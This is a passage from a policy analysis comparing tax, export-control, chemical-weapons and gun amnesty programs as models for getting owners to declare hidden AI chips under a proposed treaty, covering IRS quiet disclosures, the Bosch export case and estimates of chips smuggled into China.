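The program totals leave out people who disclosed accounts without joining the program. To find them, Johannesen and colleagues used IRS records of foreign bank account reports (FBARs), program participation and income tax. They counted program participants and people with US addresses who filed an FBAR after at least three years without one. One of the five researchers worked for the IRS, and three others were temporary employees there.

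From 2005 to 2008 about 40,000 people a year fell into these groups. Many of them had presumably just opened their first foreign account. In 2009 the number jumped to about 90,000:

$$90{,}000 - 40{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

About 15,000 of the additional people were in the disclosure program. The other 35,000 began to report their accounts without admitting that they should have done so before, which tax lawyers call a *quiet disclosure*. The value of newly reported accounts rose from $20–28 billion a year to $135 billion.

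The dollar figure is less exact than the number of people. Before 2009, filers gave only a range of values on the form, so the researchers estimated the totals for earlier years. On a few forms, the account number had run into the balance, making the account appear to be worth trillions, so the researchers capped every account at $1 billion. In an earlier draft, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2018) had put the totals at 60,000 people and $120 billion, which suggests how much the result depends on such choices.

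The method assumes that without tougher enforcement, first-time filings in 2009 would have been similar to those in 2008. The financial crisis makes this assumption questionable, but the crisis should also have affected Americans living abroad, and their first-time filings barely changed. Among people living in the United States, first-time filings rose by 65 percent for those with no account in a tax haven and by 200 percent for those with one. First-time filings for accounts in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to 4,500. The relative increase was also largest for accounts above $1 million, which people are more likely to use for storing wealth than for paying bills on a holiday home.

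People who already filed FBARs started reporting more too. The number who listed only small accounts one year and an account of over $1 million the next rose by 160 percent. A chip owner could likewise declare a small cluster on time and keep a larger one hidden, so an owner's first form may be incomplete.

### Had the quiet filers been evading tax?

Many of the 35,000 could have been honest taxpayers who had only just heard about the form. In that case their taxable income shouldn't have changed when they filed it. The researchers compared them with people who had reported the same number of accounts every year from 2006 to 2009, using the equation

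$$g(y_{it}) = \alpha + \sum_{s \neq -1} \beta_s D^s_{it} + \gamma_i + \delta_{t,\,\text{age}} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*y* is the investment income that person *i* reported in year *t*, and *g* is a function that behaves like a logarithm but also works for zero. *D* equals 1 if the person is *s* years from disclosing. The *γ* term accounts for differences in people's usual incomes, and the *δ* term removes changes that affected everyone in the same age group. *β* is the remaining change in income since the year before disclosure.

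A year after disclosure, *β* was 0.75 for people in the program, a 112 percent increase in income. For first-time filers outside the program it was 0.49, or 63 percent. Only about half of those first-time filers had filed because of the crackdown, and there was no particular reason for the others' income to jump. After adjusting for this, the increase was slightly larger among those who responded to the crackdown than among people in the program.

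The quiet filers' wages hardly changed. The additional interest and dividends also didn't appear in American banks' reports to the IRS, so the income almost certainly came from foreign accounts. The researchers conclude that many of these filers had been evading tax and had now stopped. They estimate that all these disclosures raised revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year, most of it from people who never joined a program.

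Even so, the crackdown reached only a small part of the money. Johannesen and colleagues cite an estimate that American households held about $1 trillion offshore at the time. The $100 billion disclosed in 2009 was about 10 percent of that, though some of the rest was already on record. Other research suggests that some owners moved their money to less cooperative havens or added another layer of shell companies.

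The study also treats the prosecutions, the treaties and the disclosure program as one package, so it can't show how many people would have come forward under the threat of enforcement alone. The 35,000 quiet filers clearly didn't need the program, and some of the 15,000 participants might have disclosed without it too.

### Why most people did not confess

Someone with a hidden $1 million account earning 4 percent a year, with those earnings taxed at 30 percent, would owe $72,000 in tax after six years. In the 2009 program, this person would have paid that tax, a $14,400 penalty on it, and a $200,000 offshore penalty, for a total of $286,400 before interest.

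A quiet discloser who filed no corrections for earlier years paid nothing for the past unless the IRS noticed. If it did, and imposed the maximum FBAR penalty for all six years, the cost would be $3 million plus the tax. The program is then the better choice only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 9 percent:

$$\frac{286{,}400}{3{,}072{,}000} \approx 0.09$$

If the IRS penalized only one year, the break-even chance would be about 50 percent. The fear of prison lowers both figures, perhaps by a lot. But most people with an ordinary account in a country that nobody was investigating could reasonably think their risk was below 9 percent, because the IRS had tens of thousands of larger targets to pursue first.

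People's choices fit this reasoning. About 45 percent of program participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with less than 10 percent of the quiet filers who responded to enforcement. Over 10 percent of those quiet filers, but almost no participants, disclosed an account in the Cayman Islands, which the crackdown had not targeted. Participants also had larger accounts. Only around 7,000 people corrected earlier FBARs in 2009 without joining the program, up from about 1,000 in a usual year.

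### A count needs the asset, not the confession

Quiet disclosure is a partial success for a tax office, which collects tax from then on but not the earlier unpaid tax or the penalties. A chip authority would lose less, because a registered cluster is just as useful to inspectors whether or not its owner admits to having hidden it.

The simplest policy would be to accept late chip declarations on the same form as timely ones, without asking why they were late. A separate process would handle questions of guilt for owners who wanted immunity. The American programs combined disclosure with the question of guilt, and recorded less than a third of the people who came forward in 2009. If the IRS could have made a full confession the only way to report an account, some of the other 35,000 people would presumably have stayed hidden.

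Late declaration would be harder to do quietly with chips than with foreign accounts. An account reported for the first time could have been opened last month, which protects people who are late. Chips are easier to date, so an owner who registers three-year-old H100s without a recent invoice is plainly late, or bought them from someone who was. The authority would have to promise not to pursue the owner on that basis, and the promise would need to cover companies.

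Letting owners register chips quietly would also give up some information. People in the 2009 program had to name the banks and advisers who had helped them, whereas quiet filers did not. With chips, the name of a middleman could lead inspectors to several other hidden clusters. Inspectors may also want to know whether the owner has already used the chips for a forbidden training run. An authority could pay for this information or offer broader immunity in return, but requiring it for registration would probably make the count less complete.

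### Do disclosure programs encourage evasion?

If evaders know they can disclose later for a fixed penalty, hiding money becomes less risky, and more people may try it. The best-known evidence for this comes from Langenmayr (2017), as summarized by Johannesen and colleagues. Langenmayr compared American-owned deposits in offshore jurisdictions with a *synthetic control group*, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble the United States before the disclosure program. American deposits rose in 2009 relative to that group, which Langenmayr takes as a sign that the program increased evasion.

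This is a reasonable warning, but deposits measure evasion only indirectly. Someone who started reporting a Cayman account and left the money there had stopped evading tax without changing the size of the deposit. The pressure on Swiss banks also began at about the same time. If account holders responded by moving money from Zurich to another haven, deposits there could rise even if nobody hid an additional dollar. That would still be bad for the tax authorities, but the cause would be enforcement rather than leniency.

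The program's price also matters. In the example above, hiding $1 million saved $12,000 a year in tax, while the offshore penalty alone was $200,000, or almost 17 years of savings, so nobody would open a hidden account planning to use the program. The program could still have worked as a kind of insurance, since an evader who became frightened could pay to remove the risk of prison. A free amnesty would provide the same insurance at no charge, so the objection applies more strongly to it.

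When the federal government repeated its offshore offer, the second program attracted about as many people as the first, even though it charged more, and first-time filings outside the program surged again in 2011. Some owners may have skipped the first program because they expected another. But enforcement had also become tougher by 2011, so it is unclear how many of the second program's 15,000 participants had been waiting for another offer and how many had only recently become worried.

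The wider record of tax amnesties is less encouraging. Le Borgne and Baer found few that succeeded, and Bayer and colleagues concluded from thirty years of American state amnesties that people pay less tax when they expect one. Most amnesties are meant to raise revenue quickly, often without much change in enforcement. The offshore programs were a better case because the penalty for disclosure rose each time while hiding became riskier. They don't refute the objection that amnesties teach people to wait, but they do suggest how a government could repeat one without that effect.

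### 161 cases in six years

The last offshore program closed on 28 September 2018, according to JD Supra, and on 20 November the IRS issued replacement rules that covered hidden income at home as well as abroad. Lee and Kingman, two tax lawyers, warned that people coming forward under these rules could owe 50 percent of their undisclosed offshore assets and a civil fraud penalty of 75 percent of the unpaid tax, in some circumstances for more than one year.

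Very few people accepted, and the IRS completed only 161 cases between the closure and the end of August 2024, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Voluntary Disclosure Practice Changes* (2026). The service, a watchdog within the IRS, blames the penalties and the structure of the program. These probably explain part of the low number, but many evaders had already come forward by then, and foreign banks were automatically reporting many of the accounts. The figure also excludes unfinished cases.

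The IRS also requires applicants to admit in writing that their failure to report was willful. They cannot appeal the examiner's calculation, and the IRS removes anyone who won't agree to it from the program. An owner could therefore confess and still not get the deal. In the earlier model, this raises *q*, the chance of punishment after coming forward.

### The revision proposed in December 2025

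On 22 December 2025 the IRS (2025) proposed new terms for voluntary disclosure. People correcting their returns would pay a 20 percent penalty on the unpaid tax for each of six years, instead of the 75 percent fraud penalty. People who had filed no return would pay the usual late-filing penalties. Everyone would have three months from conditional approval to file all the missing returns and pay in full.

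The reduction from 75 to 20 percent is smaller than it looks, because the old penalty applied only to the year with the most unpaid tax. The new one is cheaper only if

$$0.20 \times T_{\text{total}} < 0.75 \times T_{\text{max}}$$

where *T*<sub>total</sub> is the unpaid tax over the six years and *T*<sub>max</sub> is the amount for the worst year. This requires the worst year to account for more than about 27 percent of the total. Someone who hid the same amount every year has only 17 percent in the worst year, so the penalty would go up. For the $1 million account, it would rise from $9,000 to $14,400. The Taxpayer Advocate Service likewise warns that the yearly penalties could add up to more than the old one.

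For foreign accounts, the FBAR penalty matters far more, and the proposal doesn't say how large it would be. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls this a critical ambiguity. The penalty for six years would be $60,000, before adjusting for inflation, at the rate for honest mistakes. If the rate for deliberate concealment applied instead, the penalty for six years on a $1 million account could reach $3 million, six times what the owner would pay under the existing rules. Account owners can't sensibly decide whether to come forward without knowing which rate applies.

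Tax advisers also objected to the three-month deadline. The blog Federal Tax Procedure's *IRS Seeks Comments on Proposed Revisions to Voluntary Disclosure Procedure* (2025) notes that people could previously ask to pay in installments, or perhaps settle for less. The proposal would exclude anyone who couldn't raise the full amount in time. The Taxpayer Advocate Service argues that excluding them does nothing for compliance and suggests binding payment agreements instead. Professional groups also raised concerns about the deadline for filing and payment, according to the National Law Review (2026). Holland & Knight thinks the deadline would matter much less if the IRS confirms the low penalties, since more people could then afford to pay.

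A chip authority could make a similar mistake by giving late declarers three months to move their servers into a monitored building. Some would have nowhere to put them. It would be better to require owners to declare the chips' serial numbers and location at once, and let them arrange the move afterwards.

Even generous terms may persuade few owners to come forward if they feel safe. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS to Revise Criminal Voluntary Disclosure Program* (2025) reports that the revision came while the IRS, including its criminal division, was losing staff. In 2009 people came forward because hiding had suddenly become more dangerous. Having fewer investigators would make hiding less dangerous, so fewer people would come forward. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Voluntary Disclosure Update May Fail to Lure Rich Tax Cheats* (2025) reports that taxpayers could still hesitate to disclose.

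The comment period ended on 22 March 2026, and White & Case reported afterwards that there was no timetable for a final decision. The IRS expects any new terms to take effect six months after it publishes them. Meanwhile, evaders who expect to pay less under the new terms have a good reason to delay disclosure, and those who expect to pay more have no firm deadline for disclosing under the current terms.

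## Company disclosures under export-control and chemical-weapons law

Most of those who came forward late in the gun and bank-account programs were individuals, but companies own most AI chips. American export-control law already offers lower penalties to companies that report their own violations, including unlicensed shipments of AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, requires governments to collect declarations from private chemical companies, much as a chip treaty would require them to do with chip owners.

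### How a company reports an export violation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has a standing procedure for companies that think they have broken American export rules. It appears in *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure*, in title 15 of the federal regulations.

A company that discovers a serious violation should send BIS a short notice as soon as possible, with a contact person and a rough description of what happened. It then reviews its exports, ideally over the past five years, and has 180 days from the notice to send a full account. The account must explain how the violations occurred, list the goods and their value, and identify everyone involved. A company official certifies that the account is true, and lying in it is a separate violation.

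The short notice protects the company while it investigates. If the full account arrives on time, BIS treats everything in it as disclosed on the date of the notice, even violations the notice didn't mention. A company that reports one bad shipment in January and finds six more in May can get credit for all seven, even if investigators heard about the six in March. BIS can extend the 180 days, and may ask the company in return to pause the time limit for bringing charges. A company that misses the deadline may lose some or all of its credit, though missing it isn't a further violation.

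A company gets no credit for a disclosure if any federal agency had already learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry. Companies usually can't tell whether this has happened, which gives them a reason to disclose quickly. A company also gets no credit if an employee discloses without senior management's approval.

A company that discloses a violation receives only a "mitigating factor", which BIS can weigh as it likes. The rule expressly creates no rights, and BIS may still refer the case to prosecutors. But a company that finds a significant violation and decides not to disclose it faces a higher penalty if BIS later finds out. For minor violations, such as lost records, a brief account is enough, and BIS generally replies within 60 days with a warning letter or a decision to take no action.

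Under American rules, a person who knows that an item was illegally exported may not use, store, repair or transfer it without permission, so a company that discloses an illegal export can't keep using the goods unless the Bureau of Industry and Security allows it. The Bureau's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* guidance says officials will normally recommend approval for anyone who wants to send the item back to the United States. A company running illegally exported servers would have to switch them off until it got permission, which makes disclosure much less attractive than a chip register that lets owners keep their chips if they accept monitoring.

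### What disclosure cost Bosch

Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, sold $72.4 million of sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei between September 2020 and September 2024 without the American licenses it needed. Bosch and its suppliers made these products outside the United States, but in 2020 BIS had extended its rules for Huawei to foreign goods made with certain American technology.

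The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes how the company misread an export-control rule for four years. Eight days after the rule took effect, a compliance employee in Germany confused it with an older rule about American components and told managers that their sensors were exempt. Bosch had over 400,000 employees, but its American export-control team was mainly two people, one of whom also worked on customs and tariffs. Suppliers repeatedly warned the sensor subsidiary that the rule might apply. When a colleague in the United States sent a questionnaire that would probably have exposed the mistake, a senior manager asked to skip it because the staff were too busy with a chip shortage.

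After Bosch discovered the problem, it stopped the sales and reported itself to both the Commerce and Justice Departments before finishing its own investigation. It paid a penalty of half the value of the sales:

$$\frac{72{,}369{,}361}{2} \approx 36{,}184{,}680$$

Bosch also had to give up its $11.4 million profit, according to a letter from the Department of Justice (2026). But each department credited money paid to the other, so the total stayed at $36.2 million, about three times the profit.

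In cases that aren't egregious, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally starts from a penalty of up to half the transaction's value if the company disclosed the violation, and up to the full value if it didn't. The legal maximum for large transactions is twice the transaction's value. In February 2026, Applied Materials paid the maximum, $252 million, for exporting chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted buyer.

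Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule for when people confess, these figures imply that disclosure would have been cheaper for Bosch only if it put its chance of being caught above a certain threshold. That threshold is 50 percent if Bosch had expected to pay the full value of the sales when caught, and 25 percent if it had expected to pay twice the value. The risk of criminal charges lowers both thresholds, and so does the risk of losing the right to export, which could cost a company like Bosch far more than any fine.

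The case also suggests that a large company with a compliance department could overlook a covered chip cluster as easily as a university could.

### When prosecutors decline to charge a company

Deliberate export violations are crimes, so a company also needs to know whether the Justice Department will prosecute. Since March 2026 nearly all federal prosecutors have followed one policy on companies that report themselves, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate any victims.

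A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but doesn't qualify for this usually gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the normal range. If the aggravating circumstances are especially serious or the company didn't cooperate, prosecutors decide the outcome case by case.

Aggravating circumstances include the seriousness of the offence, how widespread it was in the company, how much harm it did, and whether the company has offended before. A disclosure must also be voluntary. Under the Department of Justice's May 2025 policy for its Criminal Division, this meant that the department didn't already know of the misconduct, no investigation was imminent, and the company came forward reasonably promptly and had no existing duty to tell the department. The 2026 policy likewise gives no credit for a disclosure that the company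 was obliged to make, and generally none for one made only to a regulator, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026).

The condition about existing duties could be a serious problem for a chip register. The register would legally require companies to declare their chips, so prosecutors could reasonably say that a late declaration wasn't voluntary. A legislature could avoid this by stating in the law that late declarations count as voluntary.

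The Justice Department's National Security Division, which handles export crimes, publicly resolved only four self-disclosed cases in the ten years before the department's new policy, according to *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026). In two of them, the organization was mainly a victim of its own employees' fraud. In the third, the software company SAP, which had made several million dollars from sales to Iran, got a non-prosecution agreement. In the fourth, an investment firm escaped charges over a company it had recently bought, but the company had to sign an agreement. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, lawyers at a firm that advises companies on such disclosures, predicted that businesses might hold back from disclosing until they saw the division spare an ordinary profit-making exporter.

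Bosch was such a case two months later. The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says there were no aggravating circumstances. But Bosch maintained that its mistakes weren't willful, and the sensors were for uses such as phones and cars. A company that knowingly sent banned AI chips to China couldn't expect prosecutors to view its offence as leniently.

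### How many companies come forward

Few figures exist on how often companies use the BIS procedure. PolicyRisk's *Report Export Rule Breakers* gives an official estimate of 660 respondents a year, each spending just under three hours on the report. The estimate seems to combine self-disclosures with tips about other people's violations, and three hours is not enough for a case like Bosch's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said that nearly all past disclosures ended with a warning letter or no action, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The firm contrasts this with the case of Exyte, an engineering company that disclosed its transactions and still paid $1.5 million. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* counts 455 warning letters and 53 administrative enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025. If all 660 reports to BIS were self-disclosures and all 53 actions had started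 with one, about 8 percent of disclosures would have led to an action. If half of the reports were tips about others, the figure would be 16 percent. Many of the 53 cases probably didn't begin with a disclosure, which would lower either figure.

Nobody knows what share of their violations companies disclose. Companies probably risk larger penalties for hiding a violation than they used to. Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, although one company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total.

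### Why the company must answer but its officers may not have to

Haynes could rely on the privilege against self-incrimination, but companies can't. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court held that a corporation can't withhold its papers on the ground that they would incriminate it, and that an officer can't refuse to produce them on its behalf. It reasoned that the state creates corporations and may therefore check whether they have abused their powers.

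*Braswell v. United States* (1988) extended this principle. Prosecutors demanded the records of two companies from Randy Braswell, their president and sole shareholder. He argued that handing them over would amount to testifying against himself. The Court held, five to four, that he had to produce them because he held them for the companies and not as a private person. It also barred prosecutors from telling a jury that Braswell himself had handed over the records. They could still use the contents against him, and a jury could infer from his position that he knew what was in them.

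The result might have been different if Braswell had run the business in his own name, because the Court had earlier let a sole proprietor claim the privilege over the act of handing over records. In Braswell's case, the Court also left open what should happen if a company has only one officer and employee, since a jury would then know who had produced the records.

A chip declaration includes new statements as well as old records, and the law protects officers more when it comes to statements. The government can't force an officer to make personally incriminating statements. But in *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court said that a company must answer official questions through someone who can do so without fear of self-incrimination. The manager who set up a hidden cluster could therefore refuse to write the declaration, but the company would have to find someone else to sign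 it, and investigators could then read the manager's name in it.

Protections for compelled statements don't cover an officer who signs a voluntary disclosure, because nobody has compelled the officer to say anything. The Justice Department's policy doesn't protect the officer either, because it covers companies but not individuals, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out. The department's letter to Bosch expressly leaves every individual open to prosecution, and it lets prosecutors reopen the company's case if new information changes their assessment.

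The American gun amnesty of 1968 protected individuals but not companies. If a chip amnesty protected only companies, the board would gain from reporting a hidden cluster, but the engineer who hid it would have a strong reason to stay silent. The board of a large company may find out anyway. In a startup with three founders, however, the people deciding whether to declare could themselves go to prison, so an amnesty that covered only the company would be worth very little to them.

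### How many smuggled chips there might be

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. It puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate has a wide uncertainty range, and older estimates are no more precise.

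| Estimate | Period covered | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch estimated the number in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gave about 700,000. The three organizations' estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the 2024 figure in the first row, and Epoch modeled its count of sellers on the same work.

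The adjustment for undetected smuggling affects the estimate most. Epoch assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the known chips really reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and two million at 10 percent.

Two companies account for some 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. One is the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed. According to the reporting Epoch relies on, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch allows in its model for the possibility that none were smuggled. Inspectors under a chip treaty would also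 compare purchases with a count on site, but in this case the comparison couldn't establish where the missing chips were.

Sellers in China offer banned chips fairly openly. CNAS (2025), the think tank behind the 2024 estimate, found 132 listings for them on three Chinese websites. The listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists direct purchases by universities and research institutes among the likely routes for smuggled chips, so some holders are probably ordinary institutions.

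### Could their holders use these rules?

The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026, when the US government charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Supermicro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Supermicro. The three face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

In a smaller Florida case involving a fake real-estate company, prosecutors say the scheme shipped 400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100, to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Authorities stopped two more shipments, one containing 50 newer H200s that the government now wants to confiscate.

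People who organize smuggling schemes would gain little from disclosure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* lists willfulness, concealment and harm to national security as reasons for a stronger response, and a smuggling ring involves all three. A front company has no reputation to protect, and disclosure would give its owners no personal immunity. They would also get no credit for disclosing after investigators had opened an inquiry.

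An honest server maker that discovers its customer has been reselling its machines to China is in a much better position. It can report the customer, show that it was deceived, and reasonably hope for a warning letter. Its report could include the serial numbers of the missing machines, which would help inspectors even if the machines were never recovered.

The current holder in China has the least reason to use the American procedure. According to Epoch, selling the chips isn't illegal there, so a Chinese university may not have broken any law its own government enforces. A reduced American penalty is worth little to a holder that American officials can't reach. The holder would also have to name its supplier and ask the US government for permission to keep using the chips, which it probably wouldn't get.

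A chip treaty would instead require holders in China to declare their chips to the Chinese government. A Chinese university with smuggled chips might then come forward if it could keep them and if China promised not to give its name to American prosecutors. The United States would find that hard to accept, since the names could help it catch the smugglers. But if it insisted on getting them, hundreds of thousands of chips could be left out of the baseline declaration.

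### How chemical companies came to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals used to make them also have lawful uses. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The treaty therefore requires each government to declare the private plants that handle such chemicals above set amounts. The threshold is 30 tonnes a year for producing phosgene and similar bulk chemicals, and one tonne for most of the rarer ingredients. Governments send the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors to check them.

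Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report to their own governments, so each country needs a law requiring them to. The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave governments 30 days to submit their first industry declarations. The United States had ratified it four days before it took effect but had no such law. Congress passed one in October 1998, and the Commerce Department published detailed regulations on 30 December 1999 that gave companies three months to file. The American industry declaration reached The Hague in the spring of 2000, about three years late.

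Inspectors couldn't make routine visits to American chemical plants until May 2000, and countries whose plants were already being inspected resented the difference. The other members didn't punish the United States for the delay. American chemical companies hadn't caused it, and their trade association had supported the treaty.

The draft chip treaty gives governments 120 days. If the United States again set a deadline for companies that fell 35 months after a treaty took effect, it would miss the treaty's deadline by more than two and a half years, even if every chip owner declared on time. A rival government might not believe that slow paperwork caused the delay. It would be safer to write the domestic rules before the treaty takes effect, and to count an owner as late only from the domestic deadline.

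The American chemical-weapons law has no amnesty for companies that miss a declaration, but its original penalties were mild. Failing to submit a required report could bring a fine of up to $5,000, and refusing an inspection up to $25,000. Knowing violations could bring up to a year in prison. Fines this low can be enough to make a chemical company comply if it makes a lawful product in a large fixed plant and gains almost nothing by hiding it. They would hardly deter the owner of a hidden AI cluster, since $5,000 is less than a sixth of the price of one H100.

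### Incomplete declarations by governments

Many governments did worse than the United States. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2004 that many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had still not submitted complete and accurate declarations, seven years after it took effect. Fewer than 40 percent of members had passed laws criminalizing the banned activities. A country without such a law can do little to force a private company to declare anything, so some of the gaps probably reflected weak administration more than concealment.

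Governments also left weapons out of their declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Albania, an original member, declared 16 tonnes of chemical agent only in 2003, after finding it in an old bunker. The other members accepted the correction without imposing a penalty, and the United States paid for most of the destruction. In 2011, Libya's new government declared weapons that Muammar Gaddafi's government had left out in 2004.

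Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, then repeatedly amended its declaration as inspectors found gaps. By early 2025 the inspectors had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved only seven. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, partly because its declaration was incomplete and partly because inspectors had concluded that it had kept using chemical weapons.

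The Chemical Weapons Convention has no formal amnesty for governments, but in practice its members forgave states that corrected their own declarations. This was easy with Albania because it was a small country that no other member feared, and its old stockpile threatened nobody. If China announced five years into a chip treaty that it had found 50,000 undeclared chips in an old warehouse, the United States would have to decide whether to treat the case like Albania's, and it would have strong reasons to suspect that the chips had been running all along.

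## Length, immunity and price compared across the cases

Some cases in the table have more than one row, because the government had records of only some of the items or changed the terms partway through. "Unknown" means nobody seems to have published a usable figure.

| Case | Time allowed | Immunity | Payment | Could owners keep it? | Prior records | Number declared | Stock estimate | Completeness |
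|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine guns, 1968 | 30 days | Use immunity, individuals only | None | Yes | Incomplete register | 57,000–65,000 | Unknown | Unknown; 9% on an unsourced guess |
| US braced pistols, 2023 | 120 days | Grace period, tax waived | None | Yes | None | 255,000 | 3–40 million | 0.6–8.5% |
| Australia, 1996–97 | 12 months in most states | Possession forgiven | Market value | Rarely | Some states only | 640,000 | 0.8–1.6 million | 40–80% |
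| Canberra's registered guns, 1996–97 | About 16 months | Same | Market value | Rarely | Full | About 3,650 | 3,800 | 96% |
| New South Wales, 2001 | 4 months | Possession forgiven | None | Yes, if a legal type | Partial | 72,000 registered, 5,772 surrendered | Unknown | Unknown |
| New South Wales, 2026 | 12 months, one reported | Not yet needed | Flat prices | Up to a limit | Full | 1,949 | Up to 274,000 | 0.7% so far |
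| New Zealand, 2019 | 6 months | Possession forgiven | 25%, 70% or 95% of base price | Only if modified or specially permitted | Military-style guns only | 61,332 | 55,000–240,000 | 26–100% |
| New Zealand's recorded guns | 6 months | Same | Same | Same | Full, with errors | 14,220 | 15,037 | 95% |
| Canada before payment, 2020–23 | 41 months | Possession forgiven, licensed owners only | None yet | In storage | Registered guns | 1,200 | 110,292 | 1% |
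| Canadian individuals, 2026 | 72 days | Same | Listed prices, capped budget | No | Registered guns | 68,717 | 136,000–518,000 | 13–51% |
| Canadian dealers, 2020 ban | About 5 months | Possession forgiven | Compensation | No | Unknown | Over 12,000 | 9,000–12,000 | Unclear; estimates too low |
| US offshore accounts, 2009 | 7 months | Usually no prosecution, but a penalty | Owner pays | Yes | A few thousand names | 50,000 people | About $1 trillion | About 10% by value |
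| US export violations | Permanent | Reduced penalty | Company pays | Only with permission | Unknown | At most 660 reports a year | Unknown | Unknown |
| US chemical plants, 2000 | 3 months | None | None | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Canada's range is wide because the number of unregistered guns is disputed. Officials estimated it by adding 25 percent to 2012 records for market growth, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025). A trade association surveyed its members' import permits and found about ten times as many. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (2021), Parliament's spending analyst, could not fully reconcile the resulting totals of 150,000 and 518,000. Both totals cover only the first ban and include dealers' guns, so the 13 percent figure is approximate.

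The dealers' row has the opposite problem, an estimate that was too low. Officials thought businesses held about 12,000 of the guns banned in 2020, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023), and later lowered the figure to 9,000. Dealers then handed in more than 12,000 in the first phase. They probably handed in a larger share of their guns than individuals did, but we can't tell how much larger without a better estimate of how many they held.

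### Length

The amnesty periods run from 30 days to more than three years, and compliance was not more complete in the longer ones. The longest, in Canada, had one of the worst results. Owners turned in about 1 percent of the registered guns in 41 months without payment, then declared perhaps half of the eligible guns in 72 days once they could claim payment. Comparisons within one country are more helpful than ranking countries by length, which is nearly useless because their terms differed in so many other ways.

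In Canberra, owners surrendered about 300 registered guns after the government extended the deadline, but some of these would have come in during the last week even without an extension. Owners had been surrendering about 70 guns a week. If surrenders had tripled in the final week, as they did in New Zealand, that week would have brought in about 210 guns. The extension would then account for only about 100 guns, or 2.5 percent of the stock.

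Rushes just before the deadline also happened in Canada and across Australia. They make long amnesty periods look more useful than they are, because many of the people who came forward late would have done so sooner if the deadline had been earlier. The American offshore programs likewise took in far fewer people a month once they had no closing date, though other things had also changed.

An extension also leads owners to expect more extensions. Canada extended its amnesty four times, and each time the owners who had ignored the previous deadline were still covered.

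Owners can have less time to comply than an amnesty's advertised length suggests. New Zealand's buyback opened in June, but owners couldn't have a gun modified until mid-September, and 1,208 modification jobs were still unfinished the following February. In 1968 American owners had eleven days' notice of a 30-day amnesty. Shea wants any repeat to last 90 days and be well advertised. That seems sensible, but more time wouldn't reduce the distrust of registration he also describes.

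If an amnesty period closes before owners know the terms, some will miss it. Once owners know the terms and the offices are open, none of these cases shows a large gain in participation from extra months.

### Immunity

No government offered two kinds of immunity for the same goods at the same time. Australia forgave possession and collected ten times as many guns as the United States registered under use immunity in 1968. This comparison can't show how much the type of immunity mattered, because Australia also paid for the guns, gave owners a year to surrender them, and had banned rifles that ordinary farmers owned.

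The offshore accounts are more informative because owners could choose between paying for protection and quietly filing the missing form without it. Only about three in ten of the people who came forward because of tougher enforcement in 2009 chose protection, and they were much more likely than the quiet filers to bank in Switzerland, where the investigation had started. This suggests that demand for immunity depends on how close the investigators seem. It doesn't show what the quiet filers would have done if paying for protection had been their only way to come forward.

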